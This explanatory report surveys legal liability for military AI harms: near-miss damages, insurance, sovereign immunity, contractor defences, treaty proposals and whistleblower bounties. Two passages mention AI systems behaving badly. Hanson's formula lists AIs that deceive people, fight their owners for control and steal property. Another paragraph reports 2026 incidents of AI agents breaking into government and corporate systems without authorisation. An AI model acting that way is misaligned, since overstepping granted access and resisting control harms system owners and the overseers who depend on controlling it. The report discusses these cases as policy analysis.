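Wentworth generally opposes punitive damages, because a bill far above the actual harm works like a ban, but allows a possible exception where harm is common and few victims sue. Weil's proposal has much the same rationale, since nobody can sue successfully over the worst catastrophes.

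### Hanson's formula

The economist Robin Hanson suggests a simpler calculation in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for an AI system that rapidly improves itself and escapes control. Hanson wants strict liability for near misses of this kind, with damages of

D = (M + H) × F^N

- D is the total that the firm owes.
- M is a fixed amount above zero, which lawmakers choose.
- H is the harm that the victims suffered.
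- F is a multiplier greater than 1, also for lawmakers to choose.
- N is the number of conditions, out of eight, that contributed to the harm.

The eight conditions are that the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide scope of tasks, intentionally deceived people, had owners who monitored it negligently, underwent a great change in values, fought its owners for control of itself, and stole property that did not belong to its owners.

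With M = $10 million, H = $50 million, F = 3 and N = 4, the firm owes $60 million × 81 = $4.86 billion. A fifth condition would triple this to $14.58 billion. M ensures that the bill is substantial even if nobody was hurt: with H at zero and four conditions met, the firm still owes $810 million. Hanson later added that much of the money should go to "a much more diffuse recipient" than the victims. Otherwise people might gain from being harmed. (Under another proposal, the fine-insured bounty, whoever exposes a violation would receive the fine.)

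Hanson wanted a formula partly to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but Weil doubts that it would. Many of the conditions are matters of degree, and a jury would still have to decide whether a system was "sorta kinda self-improving". Weil also sees no good reason to weigh all eight conditions equally. For military misuse, the larger problem is that Hanson wrote the list for AI that turns against its owners. The software that marks every man as a combatant does what its owners want. It might meet one or two conditions, so an unlawful massacre could lead to a smaller multiplier than a theft by a rogue program. Lawmakers would need a different list, perhaps including skipped tests, disabled safeguards and the number of weapons that share a fault.

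### Insurance and shared liability

A $10 billion damages award deters only a firm that can pay it. Hanson would therefore require firms that risk large damages to carry liability insurance. Weil would base the required coverage on how dangerous the system's capabilities are. A firm that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to cover the risk itself would not be allowed to deploy the system.

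Compulsory insurance forces someone other than the developer to take the risk seriously. A chief executive who thinks talk of catastrophe is silly may ignore the threat of punitive damages, but an insurer that underestimates those damages will lose money. The developer also starts paying premiums when it deploys the system, not years later after a trial. However, this works only up to the sum that insurers are willing to cover, and many policies exclude war, a serious difficulty for military products.

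The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American nuclear operators to buy insurance but caps their liability, leaving the public with the rest of the risk. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung have suggested that it might be a good model for AI. Weil disagrees, arguing that the cap removes the incentive to prevent the catastrophes that matter most.

Friedman would instead make a leading AI firm's competitors jointly cover any damage the firm could not pay for, each in proportion to its riskiness. A formula could estimate riskiness from computing power, model size and AI revenue. If a disaster cost $60 billion and the responsible firm could pay only $20 billion, a competitor with a quarter of the competitors' combined riskiness would owe $10 billion of the remaining $40 billion. Firms would then have a strong motive to watch one another, share safety tools and agree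 on common standards.

Making competitors help pay for a firm's harm could create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when others will pay. Friedman's simplest answer is that competitors pay nothing until the responsible firm has exhausted its own funds. But this could destroy a firm close to a major safety breakthrough, so Friedman also considers having competitors pay sooner, with their money treated as a loan.

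Sharing liability among firms doesn't raise the limit on what they can pay by much. Five equal firms can pay five times as much as one, but a $10 trillion war would cost a thousand times what a $10 billion insurance policy covers. Defence contractors would also struggle to monitor each other, because much of their work is secret. And as Friedman acknowledges, the scheme does little if courts rarely find firms liable.

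### Objections to near-miss damages

Weil's proposal depends on near misses being fairly common. If a catastrophe would cost ten times the largest sum a firm can insure, near misses must be at least ten times as likely as the catastrophe. In the command software example, the war costs a thousand times the $10 billion limit and near misses are a thousand times as likely, so the scheme only just works. Weil concedes that it would fail if near misses were very rare, and would want a regulator as a backstop. But the threat works as long as firms expect near misses. If the necessary precautions are cheap, firms may take them even when the bill they face is too small.

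Recent events suggest that some kinds of near miss are not rare. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists several from 2026 besides the attack on Hugging Face: OpenAI agents broke into a nonpublic Australian government Medicare portal, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems in four cases, and Google's Gemini hacked three companies during testing. But these were all failures to control AI agents, and they are weak evidence of how often an army's software comes close to starting a war.

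A further problem is that a near miss may leave nobody with a claim for damages. Nobody was hurt, for example, when Stanislav Petrov decided not to report the false warning of 1983. Automated nuclear launch could produce many such incidents, and the public might not hear of them for decades. Hanson's M would put a price on them, but someone would still need the right to sue.

Another objection is that firms may suppress small incidents without reducing the large risk. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* addresses this with a detailed formula. It starts from the total expected harm that would be too large to compensate, and gives each plaintiff a share based on how much of the expected compensable harm they suffered and how far precautions against that kind of injury would also reduce the large risk. Suppose that the command software's developer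 halves the chance of a near miss but leaves the chance of war unchanged. The damages for each near miss double to $20 billion, so the firm's average bill stays at $100 million. This is a good answer as long as the firm can pay, but here it can't, because $20 billion is above the insurance limit. The formula also doesn't help if the firm eliminates small incidents altogether or hides them.

The estimates themselves may be the hardest part. If one expert puts the chance of war at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in a million, the right award for each near miss is either $100 billion or $1 billion. Weil has several replies:

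- Every policy for reducing AI risk rests on some estimate of its size, even if nobody writes it down.
- A jury has seen how the system failed, so it knows more than a regulator who had to set rules beforehand.
- Researchers could test what the system is capable of and how likely it is to do it.
- Juries need not be accurate in each case, provided that they are not biased in one direction.

The first reply is fair, but a rule requiring desert trials can still be sensible if the regulator's estimate of the risk is off by a factor of ten, whereas a damages award based on that estimate would be off by the same factor. The last reply depends on there being enough cases for errors to average out, but a single award of $100 billion could put a firm out of business before a second case began.

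US law is also an obstacle. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of much more than nine times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. Weil thinks that courts could relax the requirement of malice or recklessness but probably won't, and that a statute giving firms fair warning might make larger awards constitutional.

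### What liability could change for the contractor

Without legal immunity, the contractor that skipped the desert trials would probably lose a negligence case, because the victims could point to a specific precaution that the contract required. Its managers knew about the omission, so the victims could also argue that it was reckless and seek punitive damages under existing law. Strict liability would also make the contractor liable if it had run the trials and the drones had still hit the wrong vehicles. That would give it a reason to test in snow and fog as well, whether or not the contract mentioned them.

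The size of the award matters more than the type of claim. The contractor in the earlier calculation gained $200 million by skipping the trials and had a 0.2 chance of paying. Here that 0.2 also includes the chance that a wrong strike happens, since without one there is no victim to sue. If the strike does $50 million of harm, compensation costs the contractor $10 million on average, far less than it gained. Punitive damages of nine times the compensation would raise the total award to $500 million and the average cost to $100 million, which is still half the gain.

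Now suppose that skipping the trials also created a 1 in 5,000 chance of a war costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $200 million, so with a 0.2 chance of paying, near-miss damages come to $1 billion ($200 million divided by 0.2). Together with the compensation, the contractor would owe $1.05 billion, or $210 million on average, which is just enough to make the trials worthwhile.

If the contractor has only $300 million in assets, it will need insurance for the threat to work. An insurer that expected to pay out $210 million would charge at least that much, and would presumably ask to see the trial results before offering a lower price. The managers would then face the cost during the project, while their bonuses were at stake. However, an army that wanted the drones early could offer to cover the contractor's losses, which would again leave the contractor with little financial reason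 to run the trials.

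## Why courts rarely reach governments and their contractors

In October 2019, during the raid that killed the leader of Islamic State, US helicopters attacked a vehicle carrying three Syrian workers home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that human observers had missed the vehicle, but Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find targets in images and video, detected it. The ground commander then called in the attack. The military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

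If Barakat had sued in an American court, the government would have had several defences, and almost any one of them would have been enough to defeat the suit.

### Suing the government

Sovereign immunity is the rule that nobody can sue a state without its consent. Congress gave broad consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) of 1946, which lets people sue the United States when a federal employee carelessly injures them, for instance by hitting them with a postal van. But the US Code's *§ 2680. Exceptions* lists exceptions to the act, and three of them matter here.

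The simplest exception excludes any claim "arising in a foreign country". The Supreme Court explained in *United States v. Spelar* (1949) that Congress did not want the government's liability to depend on foreign law. In 2004 the court added that the exception depends on where the injury happened, so it would not help Barakat to show that programmers in Virginia had made the mistake.

Another exception covers the combatant activities of the armed forces "during time of war", even if Congress has not declared war. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship in the Persian Gulf, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Some of the victims' families sued in *Koohi v. United States*. An appeals court dismissed the case because it thought the series of armed clashes between the United States and Iran at the time counted as a time of war.

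The broadest exception protects "discretionary functions", meaning choices that involve a judgement about policy, and it applies "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". Deciding which targeting software to buy, or how much testing is enough, would probably qualify. Courts have applied the exception to field tests of the herbicide Agent Orange, according to Just Security's *Can the U.S. Government Be Sued for Wrongful Death*. It does not protect an official who breaks a specific rule, because the rule left no choice to make. If a binding regulation required desert trials and an official waived them, this exception would not apply, but the other two would still block a claim from Syria.

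Whether victims' families can sue may depend on whether the attack happened at sea or on land. The Suits in Admiralty Act waives immunity for many claims that arise at sea, and it has no exception for foreign harm or combat. Two Trinidadian families are relying on it in a suit over an American strike on a boat in October 2025, The Intercept (2026) reports. Just Security expects the government to argue that the FTCA's exceptions apply at sea too. Several appeals courts, including the one that covers Boston, where the families sued, have already accepted this for the exception covering discretionary functions. In June the government asked the court to dismiss the case on procedural grounds, without addressing whether the killings were lawful, according to Power 107's *U.S. seeks dismissal of lawsuit over deadly boat strikes*. In November fishermen who say that American drones attacked them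 near the Galápagos Islands also sued, as O'Brien (2026) reports in *Fishermen hit with drone strike near Galapagos sue U.S.* Neither case is about AI, but a victory would show that families can sue over a strike at sea even if they could not sue over the same strike on land.

A foreign victim can also ask the military for money without suing. The Army's claims regulations, in the eCFR, allow some claims from overseas but exclude harm from combat. Commanders can offer condolence payments without admitting fault. In 2019 Congress authorised up to $3 million a year for all such payments, less than a third of the value US regulators put on a single life.

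### Political questions and secret evidence

Even where Congress has waived immunity, a judge may refuse to decide a case under the political question doctrine, which leaves some matters to the president and Congress. In August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the U.S. government linked to Osama bin Laden. The owners denied any link and sued. In 2010, the D.C. Circuit, an influential federal appeals court, dismissed the case under this doctrine. It held that the foreign target of a military strike cannot challenge "the wisdom of retaliatory military action" in court, according to the International Crimes Database's summary of the *El-Shifa* case.

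The doctrine is less predictable than this suggests. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, agreed that the owners should lose but thought their claims did not raise a political question. In *Koohi*, the judges said they could have decided the airliner case if immunity had not barred it, partly because the families wanted only money and the government admitted the attack was a mistake. A victim of faulty targeting software might therefore do better in court if the military admits the fault, so the military has a reason not to admit it.

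A claimant also needs evidence, and the state secrets privilege lets the government withhold it if disclosure would endanger national security. The leading case began when a bomber carrying secret equipment crashed in Georgia in 1948. The widows of three civilians on board sued and asked for the accident report, but in 1953 the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it. The report became public about fifty years later. It described poor maintenance and contained little about the equipment.

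The privilege can protect companies too. Jeppesen, a Boeing subsidiary, was sued for allegedly planning the flights on which the CIA took prisoners to be tortured. The government intervened, and in 2010 an appeals court dismissed the case because a trial would risk exposing secrets.

In a case like Barakat's, the victim would want the drone video, the software version in use, its confidence score and the threshold the operator had set. The military holds all of these and could plausibly call them secret. A victim may not even know that AI was involved. The public learned of Maven's part in the Barisha attack only years later, long after the FTCA's two-year deadline for a claim.

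### Suing the supplier

A private company has no sovereign immunity of its own, so the supplier is easier to sue. Its main protection is the government contractor defence, which the Supreme Court created in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter had crashed into the sea and its pilot drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the military's contract required one that opened outward. The court reasoned that if the government is immune for choosing a design, state law should not punish the company that builds it. The defence has three conditions:

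1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of any dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

Koesters and Lemons, who advise contractors at an American law firm, write in *The Dual-Use AI Boom* that all three conditions are harder to meet for AI than for a helicopter. They note that specifications for AI usually describe what the system should achieve, not how it should work. Updates add to the problem because the version that fails may not be the one the government tested. For example, an army might test and accept a targeting model in March, and the contractor might send out a retrained version in June that mistakes a farm truck for a missile launcher in August.

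The army approved the March version. If it also tested and accepted the June version, the contractor can argue that the approval extends to the update. If the contractor sent the update automatically, the government never considered the change that caused the strike. In either case, a contract that asks only for "accurate vehicle detection" would probably not be precise enough to support the defence. The Supreme Court said in *Boyle* that a company would generally have no defence if it sold a stock model or if the specifications did not address the defect. This weakens the position of a developer that sells the military much the same model it sells to other customers.

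Whether the June version conformed to the contract depends on how the contract measures errors. If it allows one false alarm per hundred detections, the June version might meet this target on average while producing one in twenty in the desert. The contractor will say that it delivered what the army ordered. The victims will reply that the government approved only an average, not the error rate in the desert. A more precise contract would make the government's approval easier to prove, but it would also be easier for the contractor to breach.

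The duty to warn covers only dangers that the supplier knows about. The court included it so that companies would not gain by hiding risks, but a company that never tests its updates has no known risks to disclose. A contractor that retests the model and finds the desert fault must tell the army, perhaps while drones are already using the new version. It is unclear how courts will apply a test designed for finished equipment to a product that changes every few months.

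The contractor that skipped its desert trials would also find it harder to block a lawsuit after the Supreme Court's decision in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026). In 2016 an Afghan employee of a Fluor subcontractor, secretly working for the Taliban, blew himself up at an American base, killing five people. An Army investigation blamed Fluor mainly for failing to supervise him as its contract required. Winston Hencely, a soldier whose skull was fractured in the attack, could not sue the government, so he sued Fluor. Lower courts dismissed the case because the company was supporting combat under military command, but the Supreme Court let it proceed by six votes to three. It held that contractors have no general protection in a war zone and that federal law does not block a claim over conduct the military neither ordered nor authorised. Skipping trials that the contract requires seems to be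 such conduct, unless an official agreed to it.

The decision would help an injured American soldier more than it would help Barakat. It leaves room to protect contractors where the conduct can reasonably count as the military's own decision, and a contractor will say that the commander decided to fire. The families in *Koohi* also sued the makers of the warship's air-defence system and lost, because the appeals court thought that in combat nobody owes reasonable care to the people under attack. It is uncertain whether that protection survives *Hencely*. The victims' best argument is that they are challenging the untested software, not the order to fire. But to prove that the software caused the deaths, they would probably have to ask the commander why he or she trusted it. Justice Samuel Alito's dissent in *Hencely* warned of trials like this, in which lawyers would demand sensitive documents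 and cross-examine officers about wartime decisions.

Foreign victims occasionally win. Three Iraqi men sued CACI, which supplied interrogators to Abu Ghraib prison, in 2008 over torture there, and a jury awarded them $42 million in 2024. Koesters and Lemons think that a divided appeals court's 2026 ruling in the case could make other contractors, perhaps including suppliers of targeting software, liable for conspiring with their military customers. Victims might then be able to win against an American company that knowingly built a setting for marking every adult man as a combatant, but the ruling would help them much less against a company that was only careless.

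### Who pays if the contractor loses

A contractor that loses in court may not bear the cost itself. Under Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, the Pentagon can agree to cover a contractor's losses from "unusually hazardous or nuclear" risks. A senior official must approve the agreement as helpful to national defence, the contract must define the risk, and the government pays only what insurance does not. The law's wording does not exclude software that might start a war by mistake.

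The standard clause even covers some deliberate wrongdoing. A contractor whose senior managers act in bad faith loses cover for the government's claims and for damage to its own property, but not for claims by injured outsiders. This means somebody can pay the victims, but it greatly weakens deterrence. In the earlier calculation, damages cost the contractor $210 million on average, slightly more than it gained by skipping the desert trials. If it had to insure the first $300 million and the government covered the rest, its 0.2 chance of paying would cost it only $60 million on average, and skipping the trials would again be profitable.

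Without an indemnity, a contractor has to rely on insurance, and many policies exclude losses from war. The best-known recent dispute over such an exclusion concerned the drug company Merck. In 2017 malware called NotPetya, which Western governments blamed on Russian military intelligence, spread from Ukraine and damaged tens of thousands of Merck's computers. Merck put its losses at about $1.4 billion, but its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck, holding that the exclusion did not apply to a cyberattack on a company that was not involved in any military action. The parties settled in early 2024, before the state's highest court could hear the case.

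The ruling does little to help a military supplier. Merck had property insurance, which pays for the policyholder's own losses, but a contractor facing claims from the victims of a strike needs liability insurance. An army's missile attack is also warlike action in the ordinary sense. Insurers have since rewritten their exclusions too. In 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London began requiring its stand-alone cyber policies to exclude losses from certain state-backed attacks.

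Contractors can respond to the risk of lawsuits by charging more. They were expected to reconsider their risks and prices after *Hencely*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026). If they raise prices, a government that buys dangerous software will pay part of the cost of the software's accidents, even though nobody can sue the government. An indemnity would have a similar effect if the money came from the budget of the military service that bought the software.

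### States in foreign and international courts

International law has no general exception for war. A state that commits a wrongful act is responsible for it and must make full reparation, as Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) notes in an analysis of AI-assisted targeting. A state cannot blame its software either. *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* (Sari and Evans, 2026) points out that people who delegate a task to a machine keep their legal duties. It also notes that the law of armed conflict does not oblige companies to make their products comply. The state is therefore the natural defendant, but it is hard to find a court that can hear the case.

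Courts in other countries usually have to grant a state immunity. Italian courts had allowed victims of Nazi forced labour and massacres to claim compensation from Germany, which did not deny that the acts were unlawful. In 2012 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which settles disputes between states, ruled by twelve votes to three that Italy had violated Germany's immunity. The seriousness of the crimes made no difference, because immunity concerns which court may hear a claim, not whether the conduct was lawful. Two years later Italy's constitutional court refused to apply the ruling, and in 2022 Italy created a fund to pay the victims itself.

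The US Code also makes foreign states immune unless an exception applies. The exceptions cover commercial activity, some injuries inside the United States, and terrorism by states on a US government list. None would help a family that the mid-sized state bombed in its own besieged city, unless that state was on the list and the family had an American connection.

At the ICJ, only states can bring cases, and the defendant must have accepted the court's jurisdiction. Britain is the only permanent member of the UN Security Council that accepts it generally, and it does so with reservations. States can also consent by treaty to jurisdiction over particular kinds of dispute. Iran used aviation treaties to take the United States to the ICJ over the airliner. The two countries settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting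 liability. Those families did better through their government than in an American court, but they depended on it to bring the case.

### Making states pay without proof of fault

Even a court with jurisdiction might find that a mistaken strike broke no law. The laws of war generally judge an attack by what the attacker honestly and reasonably believed at the time. If a well-tested system unforeseeably mistakes an ambulance for a tank, there may be no wrongful act, and so no duty to make reparation.

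In *War Torts* (2016), the law professor Rebecca Crootof compares autonomous weapons with the machines of the Industrial Revolution, which led to modern tort law. Crootof wants states to be liable for serious violations of the laws of war that these weapons cause, even when no individual is guilty of a crime. In "Killer Pays", a chapter of *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (2024), the legal scholar Diego Mauri proposes that states also pay for mistakes that break no existing rule.

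Mauri divides unlawful or mistaken attacks by their cause. If officials intended to hit civilians, or could have prevented a malfunction and failed to, existing law already makes the state responsible. In the remaining cases, which Mauri calls false positives, the system picks a wrong target although everyone took proper care. Courts could stretch existing duties of care to cover these cases. In 2020 the European Court of Human Rights found Finland responsible for failing to confiscate a gun before a school shooting, even though the authorities had no sign of an immediate threat. But Mauri thinks stretching these duties to cover false positives would strain the law, and that states such as the United States, Israel, China and Russia would escape such rulings because they have not accepted the authority of such courts.

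Mauri therefore proposes a new treaty modeled on the 1972 convention on damage from space objects. Under that convention, a state that launches a satellite pays for any damage it does on the ground, however careful the launch was. If two satellites collide in orbit, liability depends on fault, because both owners chose to take part in a dangerous activity. Civilians in a war, like people on the ground, made no such choice. The new treaty would keep the fault-based rules for other violations, set testing duties for autonomous weapons, and let victims apply directly to a claims commission.

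A no-fault rule would remove some of the usual objections to wartime lawsuits. A court would have to decide only whether the weapon caused the harm and whether the victims were civilians, not whether a commander acted reasonably. But deciding whether the victims were civilians can be just as hard. American forces treated Barakat's vehicle as hostile, and a state could avoid paying by continuing to insist that the victims were hostile.

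The space convention's record is not encouraging. In 1978 a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite, Cosmos 954, scattered radioactive debris over Canada. The Soviet Union eventually paid half of what Canada claimed, without expressly accepting liability under the convention. The convention provides for a claims commission, but its decisions bind the parties only if they have agreed to be bound. Mauri concedes that the first states to deploy autonomous weapons might refuse to join a new treaty.

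States have occasionally paid large sums for war damage when someone else controlled their money. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Security Council set up a commission that awarded victims $52.4 billion, paid from Iraqi oil revenues. Iraq had lost the war and was under sanctions. A permanent member of the council is unlikely to face such a commission, because it could veto the resolution to create one.

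### Which barriers a legislature could remove

In the United States, the limits on suing the military and its contractors are mostly a matter of choice. Congress wrote the FTCA's exceptions and could repeal them. It could also abolish the contractor defence, which judges created. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) lists the options after *Hencely*. Congress could leave the matter to the courts, give contractors more protection, as it has for atomic weapons testing, or limit their protection to cases where they followed specific government orders.

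| Barrier | Source | What a statute could do |
|---|---|---|
| US government's immunity at home | Long-standing doctrine; Congress sets the exceptions | Allow claims for combat or foreign harm |
| Contractor defence | Supreme Court decision | Abolish, narrow or widen it |
| Indemnity for contractors | Statute | Exclude skipped tests, or make the contractor bear a share |
| State secrets privilege | Court decisions, with disputed constitutional roots | Require judges to examine evidence in private; perhaps not force its disclosure |
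| Political question doctrine | Courts' reading of the Constitution | Give judges a clear legal standard, which makes dismissal less likely |
| Foreign states' immunity in US courts | Statute and international law | Add exceptions, at the risk of breaching international law |
| US immunity in foreign courts | International law | Consent to particular claims |
| ICJ jurisdiction | Consent of each state | Little by itself; the government has to accept jurisdiction |

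Legislators may have good reasons to keep some of these barriers. A commander who expects a lawsuit after every strike might hesitate when delay would be deadly, and an enemy could use the courts to learn how a targeting system works. These concerns support paying victims through a closed claims process, or limiting lawsuits to conduct before the battle, such as testing, but they do much less to justify indemnifying a company that skipped the tests.

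The mid-sized state's government probably controls its legislature, and a foreign parliament cannot remove the state's immunity without straining international law. Its foreign supplier is more exposed to lawsuits, because the supplier's home country could let victims sue there without waiving any state's immunity. Courts there would still have to decide whether they could judge the supplier without judging the army that used its software.

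## Paying people to report violations

A victim who sues after a strike may never see the software logs, but some of the people who built or used the software already know what went wrong. Perhaps fifteen engineers and managers know that the contractor in our example skipped its desert trials, and a reward might persuade one of them to talk. If rewards raised the chance of detection from 0.5 to 0.9, the loss needed to deter the contractor in the earlier calculation would fall from $1 billion to about $560 million. Informants can also help with attribution, since they can often name the person who gave the order.

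### Fine-insured bounties

Robin Hanson, who devised the formula for near-miss damages, would use rewards against nearly all crime. In Hanson's *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, private investigators called bounty hunters take over the work of police and prosecutors. The system, which Hanson later named fine-insured bounties, works like this:

1. The legal system sets a fine and a bounty for each crime.
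2. Everyone has to hold insurance that can pay their fines, up to a high limit.
3. A bounty hunter gathers evidence at his or her own expense and tries to prove the crime in court.
4. If the hunter succeeds, the offender's insurer pays the fine and the hunter receives the bounty.
5. Insurers lose money when their clients offend, so they monitor risky clients and charge them more.

Hanson mainly wants to stop police from protecting one another. A bounty hunter could be paid for exposing a crime by anyone, including an official or another hunter, so a few friendly prosecutors could no longer block a case. The proposal assumes that crimes are already defined, so for military AI, lawmakers would first have to define an offence, such as deploying a targeting system without the required trials.

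Clients and insurers could agree on almost any terms. In *Who Vouches For You?*, Hanson suggests that people might pay lower premiums if they agreed to let the insurer read their emails or to be punished for their friends' crimes.

Hanson's *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* explains how to set the fine:

fine = harm ÷ chance of being caught + enforcement costs

In the earlier example, skipping the trials caused about $210 million in expected harm, counting both wrong strikes and the risk of war. If courts convict half of such offenders, the fine is $420 million plus enforcement costs. The contractor owes the fine for skipping the trials, so enforcement doesn't require a near miss or a victim with the right to sue.

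### Quinn's application to AI

In 2022, Andrew Quinn proposed using fine-insured bounties against dangerous AI development. Quinn imagined a $1,000 fine in Arkansas for anyone who advanced AI, with the money going to whoever reported them. In a laboratory of 50 people, one informant could collect $49,000 from the other 49 and get their own fine back. Each new colleague would therefore be another person with a reason to report the team. Quinn chose $1,000 only as an illustration and would set the fine much higher for work that might cause a catastrophe.

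In 2025 Quinn developed the idea on a website, Extinction Bounties, giving insurers a larger role. *The Forward*, a fictional story on the site, is about a scientist who needs personal liability insurance to join an agricultural start-up. Her insurer has bought leaked evidence of shoddy construction at the company's site and wants a quarter of her salary as the premium. The evidence is too weak to win in court, but other recruits face similar demands and the company eventually goes bankrupt, so suspicion can hurt a company financially long before anyone has proof. Quinn's real example is aviation, where insurers have long refused to cover airlines that fall short on maintenance and training.

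This part of the scheme is hard to apply to armed forces. An insurer cannot inspect a classified programme unless the government clears the insurer's staff. If the government has agreed to cover the contractor's losses, the insurer has little reason to inspect. An army usually has no outside insurer, because the state bears its own losses.

Rewards can also lead to hush money. In Extinction Bounties' *The Catches*, a bounty hunter finds a laboratory secretly training a dangerous model. The fine is $50 million and the bounty is $10 million, so the laboratory offers the hunter $15 million to stay quiet. The hunter makes $5 million more by accepting than by reporting, and the laboratory saves $35 million.

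Hanson thinks such deals are harder to make than they look. Someone else may find the same evidence, and the hunter may later demand more money from the laboratory or be recording the conversation. Where the fine is much larger than the bounty, Hanson would still limit contact between hunters and insurers, but this would also prevent a hunter from warning an insurer about a crime that a client was planning. Hanson's *Expand Bounty Hunting* notes that keeping bounties close to fines avoids many of these problems, although high fines and low bounties deter more cheaply.

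Hanson would also let the bounty grow with the time since the crime, so that easy cases cost little and hard ones still attract bounty hunters. This seems a bad rule for catastrophic misuse. An engineer who knew that a major power was automating nuclear launch might wait for a larger payment, though fear that a colleague would report first would limit the delay. It would be safer to pay the most for reports made before the system enters service.

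Quinn also worries that large fines for vaguely defined offences could frighten researchers away from useful work, including work on safety. Defining the offence narrowly would help. If the contractor owed a fine for skipping or faking a trial, but not for failing one, the fine would give its engineers no reason to avoid hard tests.

### The chance that somebody talks

Quinn argues that large secret projects are hard to hide because so many people could expose them. Suppose that n insiders each have a chance p of reporting, independently of one another. (Here p is not the chance of punishment, as it was in Becker's calculation.) Each insider stays silent with probability 1 − p, and all of them do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one reports is therefore

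1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance that each insider reports | 15 insiders | 100 insiders | 1,000 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 14% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 37% | 95% | over 99.9% |

A reward that raised each person's chance of reporting from 1% to 3% would make it very hard for 100 people to keep a secret. But a state can lower that chance by threatening informants and their families. If it fell to 0.1%, the chance of exposure would be only about 10%. A state can also reduce the number of people who know the secret by not telling most of the staff the purpose of their work.

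Intimidation also undermines the assumption that people decide independently. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the secret police have frightened all 100 insiders into silence. If they have not, each insider reports with probability 5%. The average insider still has a 1% chance of reporting, but the chance of exposure is 20%, compared with 63% if insiders decided independently. Adding more insiders, even a million, would not raise it above 20%.

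The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people from the 1970s. If each of 30,000 insiders had an independent one in 10,000 chance of telling the West, the chance of exposure would have been 95%. Western governments had suspicions, but no senior scientist confirmed them until Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989. Many workers probably didn't know the programme's purpose, and those who did had good reason to keep quiet.

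### The record of existing rewards

The United States has long paid informants on a large scale. Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863, when suppliers were cheating the government during the Civil War. Under the act, a private person can sue a company that has defrauded the federal government. The company owes three times the loss plus penalties, and the whistleblower usually gets between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers.

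False Claims Act settlements and judgments reached a record $6.8 billion in the year to September 2025, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 new suits, and their new and earlier suits accounted for $5.3 billion of the total. Health care made up more than $5.7 billion, leaving about $1.1 billion for everything else, including military contracts. The total also includes a $1.6 billion verdict against a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, which has appealed, according to The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*.

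The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects in cases where these exceed $1 million. It made 65 awards worth $158 million in the year to September 2026, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). That was up from $60 million the year before but well below the $255 million it paid in 2024. Payments depend on how many cases the regulator brings, how large they are and how long they take, as well as on the number of tips, which rose between 2024 and 2025 while payments fell.

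There is fairly good evidence that larger rewards bring more reports without lowering their quality. In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos studied court decisions that made suing under the False Claims Act more rewarding in some parts of the country. People in those areas filed more suits. The government investigated for longer and joined a larger share of the suits, and a larger share were settled. If the money had mainly attracted weak claims, those shares should have fallen.

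Weak claims are still common. In an earlier paper, Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) found that only 30% of the suits in their sample ended in a settlement. The SEC has had a stranger problem. In 2024, two people sent it about 14,000 tips, more than everyone else combined, according to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*

Financial rewards also made reporting more likely in every version of a laboratory experiment described in *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017). Participants decided whether to report a manager whose lawbreaking helped the firm and harmed society. Public scrutiny encouraged reporting when the public could see the harm and discouraged it when the public could not. Scrutiny may therefore discourage reporting in secret military programmes, where the public usually sees very little.

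Better information can lead to heavier penalties. ASU News' *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017) describes a study in which prison sentences averaged 41.9 months when a whistleblower was involved and 22.5 months otherwise. The difference may partly be because serious frauds attract more whistleblowers, and the researchers advise caution because a few very large cases distort the averages. More direct evidence on deterrence comes from research described by Chicago Booth, a business school, which found that the 2010 law behind the SEC's rewards reduced the likelihood of corporate financial fraud by 12% to 22%.

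These studies support rewards for information about contractors. They provide much less evidence on rewards for information about governments, because in nearly all of them the authority receiving the report wanted the information and had the power to act on it.

### Two bills, one with rewards

Laws can protect whistleblowers from punishment at work, pay them, or do both. The most prominent American bill for AI workers, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, offers only protection. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. It would prohibit companies from retaliating against employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, consider this the bill's main strength, because many serious AI risks are still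 legal. California's law protects safety warnings only if the risk involves more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

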